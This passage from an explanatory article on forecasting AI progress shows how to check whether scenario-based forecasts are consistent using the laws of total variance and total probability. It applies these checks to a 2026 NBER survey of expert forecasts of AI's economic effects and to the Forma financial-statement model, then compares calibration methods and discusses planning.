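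| Overall standard deviation | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| Chance of a rise above 60 | 10% | 2.4% |

Her caution has made her overall forecast more confident. A long horizon is a good reason to be unsure which scenario will happen, but the probabilities she gave the scenarios already account for that. Her forecast for the rapid scenario should assume that AI progress is rapid, so moving it towards the slow and moderate forecasts counts the same uncertainty twice.

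The overall mean is still 25, so checking it won't reveal the mistake. The law of total variance can reveal it if she has separately said that her overall forecast is 25, give or take about 20. The law of total probability can too. It says that the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances in the scenarios, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. If each scenario has a bell curve, nearly all of the chance of a rise above 60 comes from the rapid scenario. That scenario's contribution was 0.2 × 50%, or 10%, and has fallen to 0.2 × 12%, or about 2%. If she still gives that rise a 10% chance overall, her forecasts contradict each other.

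These checks can show that her forecasts contradict each other, but not which one to change. They also work only if she made the overall forecast separately from the scenario forecasts, because one calculated from the scenarios will always agree with them.

Sometimes the means should be closer together. The scenarios might describe AI in 2030 while the question is about 2050, or she might realise she had exaggerated how much the pace of progress matters. If her overall uncertainty hasn't changed, any variance she removes between the scenarios has to be added within them. If she halved the distances between the means, the typical standard deviation within a scenario would have to rise from 8.2 to 17.7.

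### A survey of AI's economic effects

A 2026 study of AI's economic effects from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They also forecast economic growth, employment, household income and wealth inequality, both overall and within each scenario.

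For the two expert groups combined, the median forecast of US economic growth in 2030 was 2.0% with slow progress, 2.9% with moderate progress, 3.5% with rapid progress, and 2.5% overall. The median probability of rapid progress was 10%.

The economists' median probabilities were 39.9%, 50% and 10%, and their median growth forecasts were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. A rough check is to weight the growth forecasts by the probabilities, which gives an average of 2.4%, close to their overall median of 2.5%. Group medians don't have to satisfy the law exactly, so the close match doesn't show that each economist was consistent.

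The study then split the variance of the combined forecasts. It merged the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one. These are the results for all experts, with standard deviations in percentage points. The last two columns split the variance that remains within scenarios:

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Between scenarios | Individuals' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
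| Growth, 2030 | 1.5 | 5% | 79% | 16% |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.2 | 5% | 69% | 26% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 2.7 | 4% | 82% | 15% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 3.4 | 1% | 72% | 28% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 4.0 | 2% | 84% | 14% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 6.8 | 4% | 45% | 52% |

In the invented example, differences between the scenarios accounted for 83% of the variance. Here the share is 5% or less, and it was no higher than 7% for any outcome in the forecasts of the AI experts, the superforecasters or the public. Judging by their forecasts, the forecasters would still be almost as unsure about the economy if they learned how fast AI would progress.

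Differences between scenarios account for a small share of the total variance, partly because most experts thought rapid progress unlikely and partly because they expected it to have a modest effect on growth. If rapid progress has a 10% chance and adds 1.2 points to growth, the variance between scenarios is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.2², or 0.13, about 6% of the total. If it added 5 points, the share would be about half.

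The growth forecasts for the different scenarios may be too close together if people started from normal growth of 2–3% and didn't adjust enough for a very different world. But slow adoption, regulation, wars and recessions could also matter more for growth in 2030 than the pace of AI research. The decomposition fits both explanations. Only one of the scenarios will have happened by 2030, so we won't be able to observe directly how much growth would have differed in the others.

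The decomposition also can't test whether people's forecasts were consistent. The study fitted bell curves to each person's overall and rapid-progress forecasts, then calculated the combined slow-or-moderate forecast that would make them consistent, so the shares always add up to 100%. It also left out many forecasts, including 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 38% of the public's, possibly because no consistent slow-or-moderate forecast existed for some people. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, expects 6% growth if it happens, and forecasts 2.5% growth overall, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between the scenarios alone implies a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so these forecasts are inconsistent.

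Most of the variance in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 comes from experts disagreeing about the same scenario, so specifying a scenario doesn't settle what would happen to jobs. A median forecast for the rapid scenario would hide this disagreement, so readers also need to see the range of expert forecasts.

The scenarios also need ranges of different widths. For growth in 2030, the experts' combined forecast has a standard deviation of 2.0 points with rapid progress and 1.4 points otherwise. A correction that gave every scenario the same width would make the range too narrow for the rapid scenario or too wide for the others.

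The same researchers asked the LEAP panel a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but expected growth of 3.0% if it happened, compared with 3.3% in the main survey. The two groups of economists disagreed more about how likely rapid progress was than about its effect. If rapid progress happened, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5.0%, and a quarter of computer scientists expected 9.3% or more.

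### Learning scenario forecasts from data

With enough past cases, a model can learn how one part of the future depends on another. In *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma*, Johnson, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Forma, on the quarterly accounts of US companies. It forecasts 78 items, such as revenue and debt, up to five years ahead. In half of the training examples, they gave it about 5% of the future values and trained it to predict the rest. A user can therefore choose a path for a company's future revenue and have Forma forecast the rest of its accounts. Giving Forma the actual revenue path made its other forecasts more accurate.

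Forma's ranges contained at least the intended share of outcomes at every horizon. Forma explained more of the variance than the best of three leading language models, by 5.5 percentage points one quarter ahead and 15.9 points five years ahead. These forecasts don't show what would happen if a manager raised revenue, because companies with growing revenue differ from others in many ways.

The 32,851 companies in the data share one economy. When Johnson and colleagues tested whether Forma was really better than its rivals, they therefore treated their 327 million forecasts as 60 observations, one for each quarter in the test period. They also allowed for the overlap between forecasts made close together in time.

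### Which methods can AI forecasters use?

AI forecasters have much less data than this. They have one history and a few years of scored outcomes, many of which depend on the same advances.

| Method | What it requires | Use for AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks on scenarios | Scenario probabilities, forecasts for each scenario and a separate overall forecast | Any horizon |
| Random paths | An estimate of how large and persistent shocks are | Any horizon, for planning, if the assumptions are stated |
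| Ensemble copula coupling | A set of joint forecasts, such as one from each expert | Any horizon, if the experts' own forecasts fit together |
| One calibration slope, moved towards 1 | Hundreds of outcomes with different causes | Questions that resolve within about a year |
| A slope for each horizon | Hundreds of such outcomes at every horizon | Not yet possible for long horizons |
| Nonhomogeneous regression or member-by-member adjustment | Many past ensembles for the same quantity and lead time | Rarely, and only at short range |
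| Schaake shuffle | A long record of several quantities together | Weak, because the record is short and its trends change |

The table omits inflation because there is little reason to use it for AI. The shrunken forecast is the best guess, and anyone who wants a realistic future can draw one from the full distribution.

Even a simple correction to the width of forecasts can be hard to justify. Suppose an AI survey asks for ranges that should contain half of the outcomes, but only 7 of 20 outcomes fall inside them. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 1.5 times as wide. But even well-calibrated ranges would contain 7 or fewer of 20 independent outcomes about 13% of the time, and more often if the outcomes were related. A forecaster could reasonably widen her ranges a little, then widen them further if the next few years give the same result.

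For long-range questions, she will have to rely mostly on the consistency checks and on arguments about how the scenarios differ. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat forecasts of human-level AI as a way to organise scenarios, and that they prepare for plausible scenarios with serious consequences, even unlikely ones. A planner preparing for the rapid scenario in the example needs the original forecast of 60. If she used 42.5, the forecast moved halfway to the mean, she would be underprepared for that scenario.

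They also recommend choosing in advance which events should make planners reassess, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. An event like this should mainly change the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose it is four times as likely under rapid progress as under either of the other scenarios. The chance of rapid progress then rises from 20% to 50%, and the overall forecast rises from 25 to 38. If the forecaster had moved the means halfway, the overall forecast would have risen only to 32, half as much as it should.
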